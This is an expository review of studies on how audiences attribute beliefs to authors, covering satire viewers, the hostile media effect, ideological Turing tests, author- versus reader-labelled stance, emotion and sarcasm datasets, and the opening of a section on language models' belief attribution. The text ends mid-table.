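The makers of television programmes are real people who sometimes say what they intended, unlike Nora, Mark and Anaïs, whom psychologists invented. Their audiences often have strong opinions about the subject, but they also choose what to watch. If people who feel mocked by a satirist stop watching, a survey of the remaining viewers will exaggerate how many people think the satirist is on their side.

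### Archie Bunker

*All in the Family*, an American comedy that CBS first broadcast in January 1971, was about a bigot called Archie Bunker and his arguments with Mike, his liberal son-in-law. We know unusually well what its makers intended. At the start of the first episode, an announcer told viewers that the programme was meant to show "just how absurd" people's prejudices are. Its producer, Norman Lear, argued that this kind of satire would reduce bigotry. Critics feared that bigots would enjoy hearing Archie say what they thought.

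Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach tested the critics' prediction in a study published in 1974. *The Relationship of Dogmatism Scale Responses to the Detection of the Satire* (Johnson, 1976) reports that they surveyed 237 white high-school students in a small Midwestern town and 130 Canadian adults. They used six questions about prejudice to divide each sample into a more prejudiced and a less prejudiced half. Another eleven questions were about the programme.

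The more prejudiced half of the viewers and the less prejudiced half found the show about equally funny. The more prejudiced viewers were more likely to admire Archie over Mike and to think that Archie won in the end. Among the Americans, they were also more likely to say that Archie made more sense than Mike, although most viewers in every group chose Mike.

None of these answers shows what viewers thought Lear meant. They reflect only whether viewers enjoyed the show and whether they agreed with Archie, and a viewer could agree with Archie while knowing that the writers don't. The question of whom the programme was making fun of comes closest to the makers' intention. Less prejudiced viewers were more likely to say that it was making fun of Archie, but Johnson reports a significant difference only for the Canadians.

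An account quoted by Longreads makes the stronger claim that most bigoted viewers didn't see the programme as satire. A difference between two groups can't show that, because the more prejudiced viewers could have been less likely than the others to notice the satire even if most of them did.

Johnson's own survey of 90 students at a private school in Dallas, which reused Vidmar and Rokeach's questions about satire, suggests that the question about making fun is also ambiguous. Asked which character the show made fun of most, 47 students chose Archie's wife, Edith, and 34 chose Archie. Yet 84 of the 89 who answered another question thought that Mike made more sense than Archie. Archie insults Edith all the time, so the students who named her may have been thinking of what Archie does, while those who named Archie may have been thinking of what the writers do. Both groups could have understood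 the satire. Johnson had expected closed-minded Jewish students to be less likely to see Archie as the target, but the results didn't support this.

Self-selection could have produced some of Vidmar and Rokeach's results. Prejudiced people who realised that the show was mocking Archie may have stopped watching, so most of the prejudiced viewers who remained would be people who hadn't realised. Vidmar and Rokeach found that the more prejudiced Americans watched more often. They thought these viewers had misunderstood the satire and then become regular viewers because the show seemed to support them.

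John Brigham and Linda Giesbrecht surveyed 118 white and 71 black adults in a Southern city in 1973 and found no strong link between racial attitudes and how often people watched the show. That makes self-selection a less likely explanation, at least in their sample. The more prejudiced white viewers again tended to like Archie and to think his views on race were valid, but this is mostly evidence that people with racist opinions agree with a racist character.

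Stuart Surlin surveyed 265 viewers in Athens, Georgia, asking separately whether they liked each character and whether they agreed with that character. Viewers who scored low on a dogmatism scale could like Archie while disagreeing with him, whereas those who scored high tended to agree with the characters they liked.

### Stephen Colbert

In *The Colbert Report*, the comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative pundit of the same name, and he rarely dropped the act. For *The Irony of Satire* (2009), LaMarre, Landreville and Beam showed 332 American students a three-minute clip in which Colbert interviews Amy Goodman, a left-wing radio host, about the Iraq war and tells her that conservatives are right and liberals are wrong. The students placed themselves on a seven-point scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative", and used a five-point scale to rate how far they agreed with statements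 about Colbert.

| What students rated | What the answer reveals | Difference between "very conservative" and "very liberal" students |
|---|---|---|
| Colbert means what he says in the clip (three statements) | whether they think he is sincere | conservatives agreed more |
| He personally dislikes liberal groups and disagrees with liberal ideas (two statements) | attributed belief | about 1.5 points |
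| He is socially conservative | attributed belief, or a description of the character | about 0.7 points |
| He was funny | enjoyment | about 0.1 points, not significant |

The differences in points are the estimated effect of one step on the political scale, multiplied by six. Conservative students were also somewhat more likely to call Colbert a Republican, though this result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

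Students on both sides laughed about equally but disagreed about what Colbert thought. Measuring only laughter would not have revealed that disagreement.

Politics had a real but modest effect. It explained about 6% of the variation in how sincere students thought Colbert was, beyond what their sex, age, viewing habits and other background explained. Women were more likely than men to think he meant it, and that gap was as large as the one between "liberal" and "conservative" students. LaMarre and colleagues had a theory about politics but none about sex. On average, students leaned towards agreeing that Colbert personally disliked liberal groups (3.58 out of 5), although the average student was slightly left of "moderate". Students therefore didn't divide neatly by politics into those who got the joke and those who missed it.

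Some apparent mistakes may not be mistakes, because "Stephen Colbert is socially conservative" is true of the character, who shares the comedian's name. The statements with "personally" are clearer, and they also produced a larger difference.

LaMarre and colleagues relied on an earlier analysis of the show's content rather than asking Colbert what he meant. That analysis concluded that he was parodying conservative pundits. This is good evidence that he was not sincere when he told Goodman that liberals were wrong, but weaker evidence about whether he agreed with her, since a comedian can mock a pundit without sharing the guest's opinions.

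Self-selection is less of a problem here than with Archie Bunker. The students watched the clip for course credit, whether or not they liked the programme, and LaMarre and colleagues adjusted for how often they had seen it before. But everyone saw the same clip and there was no comparison group, so the study can't show why politics made a difference. Conservative students may have wanted Colbert on their side. They may also have found his remarks more sensible, and so had less reason to suspect a joke, as the principle of charity would predict.

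Conservatives might also take deadpan remarks more literally, whoever makes them. To rule this out, researchers would need to test a satirist who pretends to be liberal and see whether liberals, rather than conservatives, think the satirist is sincere. Heather LaMarre told WNYC's *Truth or Satire* that this would be very difficult until there was someone who stayed in character on and off camera.

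LaMarre and colleagues also asked students for their own opinions about embedded reporting, in which journalists travel with military units. Conservatives tended to favour it and to think that Colbert did too. Once the researchers accounted for the opinion each student attributed to Colbert, students' politics no longer predicted their own opinions. The researchers suggest that what viewers think Colbert believes may influence their own beliefs. The influence could equally run the other way, because students answered both questions in the same survey. Those who favoured embedded reporting may have taken the shortcut of assuming that Colbert agreed with them.

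### News coverage that both sides call hostile

In November 1980, *Time* magazine printed two readers' letters about the same article on Ronald Reagan, who had been running for president. One reader called the article a "slick hatchet job". The other asked why the magazine hadn't just endorsed Reagan.

Vallone, Ross and Lepper quote both letters in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), but note that readers who are happy with an article rarely write in. They telephoned 160 voters three days before the election, and 66% said the media had been fair. Of those who saw bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. But these voters may have been thinking of different programmes and newspapers.

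To remove that problem, Vallone and colleagues showed the same 36 minutes of American television news to 144 students at Stanford University. The reports covered a massacre in September 1982, when Lebanese militiamen killed civilians in two refugee camps in West Beirut after Israeli troops had moved into that part of the city. Of the students, 68 described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab, and 49 as neutral or mixed.

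| | Pro-Israeli | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Editors' personal views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

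Each side thought the coverage favoured the other, a pattern now usually called the *hostile media effect*. Each side also inferred that the editors' personal views were the opposite of its own.

Nobody asked the editors, so we can't tell which side judged them more accurately. Vallone and colleagues had no independent measure of fairness either. The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students, but the answers of the neutral students who knew most about the conflict were roughly midway between the two sides.

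The researchers recruited some students through pro-Arab and pro-Israeli associations and told participants that the study was about media coverage. People with a grievance against the media may have been especially keen to join. Their participation could have made the effect look bigger, but it can't explain why the two groups saw bias in opposite directions, since everyone watched the same tape.

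Vallone and colleagues had earlier failed to find the effect when they showed Reagan's and Jimmy Carter's supporters particular newspaper and magazine articles after the election. Few of those participants still cared much about the campaign.

Later research suggests that the effect is fairly reliable. Krismer (2020), in *The Hostile Media Effect*, combined 46 results from 23 studies in which opposing groups judged the same material. On average, their ratings of bias differed by 0.67 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93), and four tests found no sign that disappointing results had gone unpublished. An earlier meta-analysis by Glenn Hansen and Hyunjung Kim found a correlation of 0.30 across 34 studies, equivalent to a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations between two equal-sized groups. Krismer criticises it for its statistical methods and for mixing different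 kinds of study. Some of its studies were surveys about the media in general, in which each side may have had different coverage in mind.

Krismer's average also includes studies of coverage that was slanted. If a newspaper openly supports the bridge, both sides may say so, but the bridge's opponents will usually think the slant is stronger. Researchers call this the *relative* hostile media effect. The two sides can therefore differ in the way Krismer measured even when both are right about the direction of the slant.

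### What people mean when they call a report biased

To call a report biased is to compare it with the report one thinks the journalist should have written. We can write this as

b = s − f

where s is the slant that a reader finds in the report, f is the slant that the reader thinks a fair report would have, and b is the bias the reader complains of. Suppose a newspaper gives equal space to people who think the bridge was worth the money and people who think it was a waste, and both sides agree that it did, so that s is 0. A supporter who thinks the evidence is overwhelmingly in the bridge's favour might put f at 3, and so find a bias of −3. An opponent who puts f at −3 will find a bias of +3. They understand the report in the same way and still accuse it of opposite faults.

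Lee Ross, who co-wrote the Beirut study, used colours to explain this to The Washington Post. If one person thinks the world is black and another thinks it is white, both will see someone who calls it grey as biased.

Vallone and colleagues found evidence that s also varies. The two sides remembered very different proportions of favourable references, and each expected neutral viewers to turn against its own side. Partisans would surely rather believe that neutral viewers would agree with them, so this prediction probably reflects what they thought was in the programmes. The groups still disagreed about bias after the researchers adjusted for these differences in perceived content, which suggests that f also matters. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on students' rough impressions of half an hour of television.

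A question about bias therefore doesn't measure what readers think a journalist meant, or even whether they think the journalist intended to mislead anyone, since a reporter can produce a lopsided story because only one side answered the phone. The question about the editors' personal views comes closer to measuring the beliefs that students attributed to them, but the students may have inferred those views from the bias they had already found.

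These students attributed the opposite of their own views to the editors, whereas Colbert's audience tended to think that he shared theirs. If people used their own opinion as the prior for the author's, they would produce the second pattern but not the first. The material may explain the difference. Viewers could take Colbert as sincere or ironic, whichever suited them, but the news reports were plainly serious, so viewers compared them with what they thought a fair report would say. Krismer also describes Albert Gunther and Kathleen Schmitt's suggestion that partisans are more likely to see hostility in a message that will reach a mass audience. But Colbert also had a large audience, so reach can't be the whole explanation.

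An editor who wants to predict how many readers will complain about a report on the bridge should therefore find out what readers think of the bridge. Their opinions largely determine f, and may predict complaints better than a record of what readers think the reporter meant.

### Passing as an opponent

The studies so far ask people to judge what somebody else thinks. Another approach is to ask them to speak as if they thought it. In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an *ideological Turing test*, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass as a human in conversation. To pass, people have to state an opposing view so well that nobody can distinguish them from those who hold it. Caplan was responding to a claim by the economist Paul Krugman, quoted in Matuschak's *Ideological Turing test*, that liberals can explain the conservative view coherently because they listen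 to conservatives.

Americans in both parties seem able to pass as members of the other. In *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test*, researchers randomly assigned members of each party to write 100 words beginning either "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because". Other people then tried to tell which statements were real. Both parties imitated the other convincingly. The study had 1,648 participants, according to the blog Experimental History.

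The researchers knew which writers were pretending, so, unlike Vallone and colleagues, they could check whether readers were right about an author. Because the writers were assigned at random, the pretenders weren't just the people who most enjoyed posing as the other side.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, used a different standard. They recruited 600 people in Britain on opposite sides of a debate about Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines or veganism. Each participant gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer, and three that someone on the other side might. Vegans, for example, imagined chatting with someone who wasn't vegan and wrote down what that person might say. An argument written for the other side passed if people who held that view agreed with it at least as much as they agreed with arguments from their own side.

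Brand and colleagues report high levels of mutual understanding on all three topics. A summary on the website Product on Purpose gives pass rates between 54% and 71%. People who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. Perhaps understanding opponents makes people more generous towards them, or generous people listen to their opponents more. The participants all belonged to Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and may have been more patient with the other side than people who don't sign up for studies.

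Agreement ratings don't quite measure what Caplan had in mind. People who eat meat would probably agree strongly that "Meat tastes good", but any vegan could write that without understanding much about them. A bland statement that everyone accepts would also get high ratings, though Brand and colleagues collected ratings from both sides, so researchers can at least check for such statements. An unusually clever argument might win agreement but fail Caplan's test, because hardly anyone on that side talks like that.

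*The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) used the test as a treatment, to see whether it would make people less hostile to their opponents. The 203 participants defended either their own side or the opposite one, in a debate or in writing. A fall in hostility wouldn't show that participants understood their opponents' arguments better, because hostility is an attitude towards people.

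### What the test leaves out about reading

A person who passes can describe a set of beliefs without holding them. This is strong evidence against the idea that people can only represent opponents as holding some version of their own opinions. Failing is harder to interpret, because a convinced Remainer might understand the case for Brexit well but be unwilling to make it sound good.

But people taking the test don't have to interpret a text. A reader who thinks the bridge was a waste might write an excellent defence of it by mentioning ambulances and shorter journeys, as its supporters usually do. In the probability calculation, this reader has a good idea of what a supporter would write, but still has to decide whether this columnist is one, and may wrongly take "money well spent" as a joke. The columnist's own reasons may also differ from the usual ones.

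Brand and colleagues cite a rule from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that fits reading better. Before criticising someone, you should restate their position so well that they thank you for it. The judge is the particular person whose position is restated. Researchers could apply the rule by asking supporters and opponents of the bridge to summarise the same column, and having the columnist mark the summaries without knowing who wrote them. If opponents' summaries scored lower, their opinions might have affected what they took the column to mean, although they might also have read it less carefully.

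When someone passes Caplan's version of the ideological Turing test, the judges have failed to work out from the text whether its author believes it, though they may have understood every sentence. A pretender can learn what the other side says, so the words alone are weak evidence of what the author believes. Colbert's conservative viewers were in a similar position. He was a comedian pretending to be a conservative, and some of them thought he really was conservative.

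## Annotated texts: what authors say they meant and what readers report

Nobody asked the Beirut editors or Colbert what they had meant. Computational linguists have sometimes asked writers to label their own texts. More often, they have asked other people to label the texts and then treated those labels as if they came from the writer.

### How researchers make an annotated collection

An annotated collection is a set of texts that people have labelled, usually to train or test software. Researchers gather the texts, write instructions and recruit annotators, who are often crowd workers. Several annotators label each text independently. Researchers then measure how much the annotators agree, and usually combine their labels into one by majority vote.

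Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues (2026), in *Mawqif-XT*, did this with 996 Arabic tweets about women driving, electric cars and a school year of three terms. Three annotators decided whether each author was for or against the thing in question, or neither, and a fourth settled disputes. All three chose the same stance for 63% of the tweets. Annotators sometimes agree by luck, so researchers also report a corrected figure called kappa:

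κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is how often the annotators agreed, and P_e is how often they would have agreed by chance. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The score for stance was 0.564, which counts as moderate agreement.

The three annotators were instructed to label the author's "intended stance", but no author took part, so the labels are readers' judgments of what the author meant. Even a kappa of 1 would show only that the annotators agreed, since all three could have missed the same joke.

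### How the question decides what a label records

Buechel and Hahn (2022) use the headline "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final" as an example in *EmoBank*. The journalist who wrote it may have felt nothing, while Italian readers were delighted and French readers were not. An annotator asked to label "the emotion" of the headline could reasonably choose any of the three.

Buechel and Hahn therefore gave crowd workers two tasks on about 10,000 English sentences from news, fiction, letters and other sources. In both, workers used five-point scales to rate how happy, excited and in control people felt. For one task, they rated the author's feelings by answering the question, "how does he or she feel while writing it?" For the other, they had to imagine how people would react on average, ignoring their own opinions and experiences as well as they could.

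| Question | Who answers | What the answer records |
|---|---|---|
| What did you feel as you wrote this? | the author | the author's feeling |
| What does the author feel? | a reader | the feeling this reader attributes to the author |
| How would people feel when reading this? | a reader | a prediction about other readers |
| How do you feel when reading this? | a reader | the reader's own feeling |
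| Does the writer agree that global warming is serious? | a reader | attributed belief |
| Do you agree that global warming is serious? | a reader | own opinion |

EmoBank contains answers to the second and third questions. For the "writer" ratings, workers judged sentences that other people had written. For the "reader" ratings, they estimated how an average reader would feel instead of reporting their own feelings. Buechel and Hahn asked about an average reader because they wanted more objective grounds for excluding careless workers.

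Workers agreed slightly more in the reader task than in the writer task. On average, each worker's ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with the final ratings in the reader task and 0.61 in the writer task. The reader ratings were also more emotional. Buechel and Hahn conclude that the reader's perspective is superior. It may produce better training data, but a researcher who wants to know how writers feel can't find out by asking about readers instead.

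Later users of a collection can easily lose track of which question the annotators answered. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) asks a language model how a text "makes you feel as a reader" and presents this prompt as following EmoBank's protocol, although EmoBank's workers had to set their own feelings aside. Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, asked annotators whether *the writer* probably agreed that global warming is a serious concern. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) says these annotators labelled each sentence with whether "they agreed, disagreed, or were neutral". Someone relying on that description could mistake the labels for a survey of Americans' views on the climate.

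Sometimes the original instructions are unclear too. A sentence can name an emotion, imply that a character feels it, or evoke it in the reader. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) observe in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* that guideline writers have to decide which of these counts but rarely state their choice explicitly.

### An early collection of interpretations

Most collections give each text a single correct label, but Allein and colleagues wanted to preserve the different ways people understand a sentence. They asked about the author's thinking, which makes their work an early attempt to model interpretations separately from opinions.

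They collected labels in two rounds. In the first, crowd workers read 6,820 sentences from 396 posts on Change My View, each shown with its post's title. The workers marked every person or group mentioned, apart from the author, and said whether the author implied that any of them had a character trait, such as being greedy or loyal. Two workers read each sentence, and a third broke ties. This left 2,018 sentences that seemed to imply a trait.

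In the second round, at least five workers read each of these sentences. They rated their attitude towards the author, then rewrote the sentence in their own words to reflect its "hidden messages". Finally, they described any trait the author implied, said whether it was good or bad, and placed it in a scheme based on Aristotle's ethics. In this scheme, a virtue lies between too little and too much of something, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. After removing poor answers, the researchers had 9,851 interpretations.

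In 291 sentences, or 14.42%, all the workers agreed that the author had judged somebody. A majority in the first round had already found a judgement in every sentence tested. The low rate of unanimous agreement is still compatible with most readers finding a judgement most of the time. If each of five workers independently had a 68% chance of finding one, all five would do so in only about 14% of sentences.

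What workers said about the traits they found is stronger evidence of disagreement. Their agreement on whether a trait was good or bad had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.354. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

In one sentence, the writer complained that the African National Congress had used its majority in South Africa's parliament to pursue Marxist policies instead of building the country. One worker's interpretation went well beyond the words: "Author is supporting apartheid." Another worker left out the complaint and wrote that the country had given importance to socio-economic policies.

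It isn't always clear whose view an interpretation expresses. One sentence mentioned adults who change jobs just to earn more, and a worker's interpretation was "Capital pursuit is not worth moral sacrifice." The worker may have thought the author was saying this or been giving their own view. The researchers could have avoided the problem by having every answer begin with "The author is saying that".

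### What the 2023 models did

Allein and colleagues used the collection to train two language models, GPT-2 and T5, which date from 2019 and 2020. For each interpretation the model had to produce, its input included:

- the sentence and the title of the post;
- the reader's attitude towards the author;
- the judgements that this reader had found in the sentence.

In one setup, the model wrote one reader's interpretation at a time. In another, it received every reader's ratings and wrote all the interpretations together.

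T5 did much better than GPT-2. When the models wrote one interpretation at a time, T5 scored 31.6 out of 100 for word overlap with the reader's own interpretation, and GPT-2 scored 8.2. GPT-2 often wrote nonsense, such as "jobs are jumping". Two people with degrees in English linguistics examined 361 interpretations from one of the T5 models. They classed 7% or 13% as exact copies of the original sentence, depending on the judge, and about 18% as paraphrases. Most of the rest differed in meaning but were related to the sentence. For "But the Democrats?", the model wrote "The author wonders if the Democrats are incompetent."

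These scores are weak evidence of what newer models can do. The choice of inputs still matters, because the inputs included the judgements each reader had found in the sentence, and finding those judgements is part of interpreting it. The models therefore could not have predicted how a new reader would understand the sentence.

The attitude rating has a similar problem, because workers gave it after reading the sentence. Someone who thinks an author supports apartheid will probably dislike that author. Attitude and interpretation may therefore be linked because interpretation affects attitude.

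Allein and colleagues suggest that interpretations could help content moderators. They scored the sentences and interpretations with a tool that estimates what share of people would find a text toxic. In the training data, 15% of sentences had at least one human interpretation that scored at least 20 percentage points higher than the sentence. Some readers may have noticed a veiled insult and others may have imagined one. A moderator who acted on the most hostile interpretation would sometimes punish people for things they never meant.

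We can't distinguish these cases because the data don't include the authors' own explanations. The data also lack the workers' opinions on the topics, so we can't tell whether workers who disagreed with an author were more likely to misunderstand.

### Sarcasm that authors identified themselves

In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had posted. The users also explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrote it to say the same thing without sarcasm. The final collection contains 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets.

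For a fifth of the collection, three other people judged whether each tweet was sarcastic, and the majority decided.

| | Readers thought it sarcastic | Readers thought it not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant it sarcastically | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm. Of the 111 tweets they thought sarcastic, 45% were not.

That second figure depends on how common sarcasm is. In this sample, about one tweet in five was sarcastic. If only one in twenty were, and readers made mistakes at the same rates, about 78% of the tweets they thought sarcastic would be sincere. The bridge columnist's sincere readers should therefore worry about seeing irony that isn't there as well as missing jokes, because where irony is rare, most of what people take as ironic may be sincere.

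One user tweeted thanks to a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The user told the researchers that the writer had accused them, in front of a large audience, of lying. Someone who saw only the tweet could hardly have guessed this. Whether a reader who thought the thanks were sincere misread the tweet depends on how much authority we give its author over its meaning.

The authors' labels aren't perfect either. The oldest tweet was from 2008, so some people may have misremembered what they meant. Oprea and Magdy also received 1,236 tweets that their authors called sarcastic, but kept only 777. They lost just one non-sarcastic tweet, so they must have dropped nearly all of the missing sarcastic tweets individually, probably because a linguist found the authors' explanations unclear or unjustified.

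Many earlier researchers relied on hashtags such as #sarcasm instead of asking authors what they meant. Oprea and Magdy looked at an older collection whose annotators had seen the tweets without these tags, and found that the annotators had judged 58% of the tagged tweets not sarcastic. Perhaps people add the tag precisely when they think readers would otherwise miss the sarcasm. None of the tweets in iSarcasm had such a tag. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) introduces a newer collection of replies in conversations, with labels from both authors and readers. For the reader labels, 360 people rated how sarcastic other people's replies were.

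### Emotions that authors identified themselves

On Vent, a social network, users tag each post with an emotion from a fixed list. Kumar and Jaidka (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, asked 513 people to guess the tags. Some posts kept their emojis, capitals and stretched spellings, and others appeared without them. The researchers estimated how often readers chose the author's tag:

| | Cues removed | Cues kept |
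|---|---|---|
| Literal posts | 56% | 69% |
| Sarcastic posts | 51% | 38% |

Cues helped with literal posts. They seem to have done harm with sarcastic ones, though the estimate of 51% is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 33% to 69%). Kumar and Jaidka also compared each participant's scores directly and say cues helped even with sarcasm. But their results table lists the sarcasm comparison in the opposite order from the one for literal posts, which suggests they misread a negative sign.

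A language model labeled the posts for sarcasm, and two researchers checked its decisions. These are therefore reader labels, unlike the emotion labels, which came from the posts' authors.

A reader who guesses wrong may still have understood the text. In one post, the author reported feeling better after cuddling a cat and said they loved "caaaats". The tag was "happy", which 40% of readers chose, while another 14% chose "amused". Those who chose "amused" probably understood the post quite well.

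For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 authors, who chose all the emotions they had expressed from a list of 27, or "neutral". Three people who shared the author's age group, sex and race also labelled each post, as did three who differed in at least two of these. For a typical emotion, a majority of the three similar readers found it in 29% of the posts where the author had reported it, compared with 24% for the other three.

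Readers were best at identifying an author's emotion when the author named it or used words such as "thank you". They did badly with posts such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Some authors chose the label "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional.

Other studies ask people what they felt, which isn't always what they meant to convey. A furious customer may write a polite request for a refund, and an employee who sees only a polite request has understood the message. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compares the emotions that participants in customer-service conversations reported with labels from three outside annotators. Agreement averaged only 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha.

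In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' labels and used the models to predict speakers' own reports. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored about 0 for how activated speakers felt and 0.3 for how pleasant the feeling was. The pleasantness score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when speakers talked about something personally significant.

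| Study | What authors or speakers reported | How well others matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Oprea and Magdy | whether a tweet was sarcastic | found 70% of the sarcasm; 45% of the tweets they thought sarcastic were not |
| Kumar and Jaidka | the emotion tag on a post | 38% to 69% correct, depending on the kind of post |
| Li and colleagues | emotions expressed in a post | similar readers found 29%, others 24% |
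| *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* | emotions felt in a conversation | agreement of 0.21 |
| Buechel and Hahn | nothing | no comparison possible |

These figures can't show which tasks are harder, because a yes-or-no answer is easier to match than a choice among 28 labels. But they show that agreement among readers isn't enough to establish what the author meant.

### What an author believes beyond the text

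Political stance is also hard to label because an author's opinion may not appear in the text. *ConStance* (2017), a paper on tweets about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, points out that an annotator could correctly see no stance in a tweet and still be wrong about the user's stance. The annotator would have inferred the tweet's meaning correctly but attributed the wrong belief to the user. The paper adds that nobody can be completely certain of a user's stance without interviewing them.

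*(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (2021) uses survey answers from the same people whose tweets it studies. Five of the researchers read the tweets and judged, for example, whether each user was for or against vaccines. They also rated their confidence, giving the highest rating only if the tweet stated the stance explicitly, which separates what a tweet says from what a reader guesses about its author.

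### Whether annotators' opinions affect their labels

Luo and colleagues tested whether annotators' politics affected their labels. They took 2,050 statements about global warming from American news articles and asked 398 crowd workers whether each statement's writer probably agreed that global warming is a serious concern. Eight workers judged each statement.

Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other workers to say that the writer agreed (for example, about 42 statements in 100 rather than 40). Luo and colleagues had expected this, because people sceptical about global warming may be quicker to see a statement as exaggerating the threat.

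If sceptics had attributed their own opinion to the writers, they would have judged *fewer* writers to be concerned. The result is more like the hostile media effect, though much smaller.

Party membership is also only a rough guide to opinion. The researchers asked workers for their own views on global warming, but their published estimates cover only party, age, sex and education. The estimates therefore group Republicans who worry about the climate with those who don't.

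It is also unclear who "the writer" was, because Luo and colleagues had extracted the statements from longer sentences. For example, they would take only "Global warming is serious" from "Mistaken scientists claim that global warming is serious". The journalist who wrote the full sentence plainly disagrees with the extracted statement, but an annotator who sees only the extract would say that its writer agrees. The labels therefore describe whoever might have written the extract alone. Some extracts, such as "The global warming debate is over", could have come from either side.

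Luo and colleagues also tried to remove each worker's bias from the final labels. In their model, the probability that worker j gives statement i the label k is

P(k) ∝ exp(v_j q_ik + (1 − v_j) w_jk)

Here q_ik is how well the label fits the statement, w_jk is how much the worker favours that label regardless of the statement, and v_j is how much attention the worker pays to the statement. The final label depends on q, which makes sense for estimating how a typical reader would see a statement, but anyone who wants to predict how particular readers will see it should keep w.

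Newer work suggests caution about attributing readers' disagreements to their opinions. In the study by Li and colleagues, readers who resembled the author in age, sex and race did slightly better, but the researchers did not match them on beliefs. Öhman and colleagues re-examined labels that three research assistants had given to 1,677 passages of Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One assistant had named an emotion in 1,593 passages and another in only 184, and many of the apparent disagreements were passages that one assistant had labeled and another had left blank. In a larger collection, Öhman and colleagues also distinguish raters who apply many labels from those who apply few.

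To test properly how annotators' opinions affect their reading, researchers would have to measure their views on the topic and compare the annotators' labels with the author's own. Without the author's labels, researchers could show that supporters and opponents of the bridge understand a column differently, but not which side understands it better.

### Recording the author's aim and the reader's stance separately

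Mire and colleagues go further than most in separating what readers attribute to the author from what readers think and feel themselves. Suppose someone on a local forum tells how the new bridge got an ambulance to her father in time. Under their scheme, "overall goal" could record that readers think she wants to persuade them that the bridge was worth building, while "stance" could record that they oppose this view. The scheme also has separate dimensions for the emotion readers attribute to the author and for their own feelings about the story.

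The responses to the researchers' 6,140 Reddit stories are predictions by a language model they trained to imitate a larger one. Both models received summaries of the conversation so far and of the community's purpose and values. Crowd workers considered at least 94% of the predictions they checked plausible, and at least 78% very or somewhat likely.

These judgements don't show how many readers would respond in each way. "Readers would support her view" and "Readers would oppose her view" might both be plausible on a forum divided over the bridge. The workers also judged each dimension separately, so their answers don't show whether the readers who think the author wants to persuade them are the ones who oppose her. To find that out, researchers would have to ask the same real readers both questions.

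### Choosing questions to suit a purpose

For the bridge column, the right questions depend on what the researcher wants to learn.

| Purpose | What to ask readers | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect misunderstanding | What is the columnist telling you about the bridge? | the columnist's own answer to the same question |
| Predict how readers will take the column | the same question, put to many readers | what those readers know about the columnist |
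| Predict agreement | the same question, and "Was the bridge worth the money?" | nothing from the columnist |
| Predict persuasion | both questions, and whether the columnist is honest and well informed | readers' opinions of the bridge before they read the column |
| Learn what the columnist believes | nothing | a private answer from the columnist |

Detecting misunderstanding doesn't require readers' own opinions, though these might help explain why some readers went wrong. The author and the readers should choose from the same short list of answers, because otherwise some of the gap between their answers will come from differences in wording, as with "happy" and "amused". It would also help to show readers the whole column under its usual byline, since people who see a sentence out of context can make mistakes that ordinary readers wouldn't.

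To predict persuasion, researchers also need to ask readers what they themselves think of the bridge. Suppose 100 readers all think the bridge was a waste, and 15 of them mistake the columnist's sincere praise for sarcasm. If a researcher asks, "Do you agree with the columnist?", those 15 will say yes. An editor might conclude that the column persuaded 15 people, when it persuaded no one.

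## Tests of language models as readers

A language model asked what the columnist thinks of the bridge may give an answer about the bridge instead. Models learn from a huge amount of text and can answer many factual questions without looking anything up, so a model asked what a writer believes may give the answer that its training makes most likely to be true. It would then be taking the same shortcut as in the probability calculation, with its training in place of the reader's opinion.

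### Whether a model acknowledges a false belief

In a simple test from *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), a person states a belief and then asks the model whether they hold it. In one item, the person says they believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and asks, "Do I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis?" The model can answer "yes", "no" or "undeterminable". The correct answer is always "yes", whether or not the belief is true.

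Suzgun and colleagues found that when the belief was the asker's own, models answered correctly for 92.1% of true beliefs but only 54.4% of false ones. Accuracy on false beliefs was higher, at 80.7%, when the belief belonged to someone else, James or Mary.

The 2025 journal version covers 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives these averages:

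| | Models older than GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-4o and later models |
|---|---|---|
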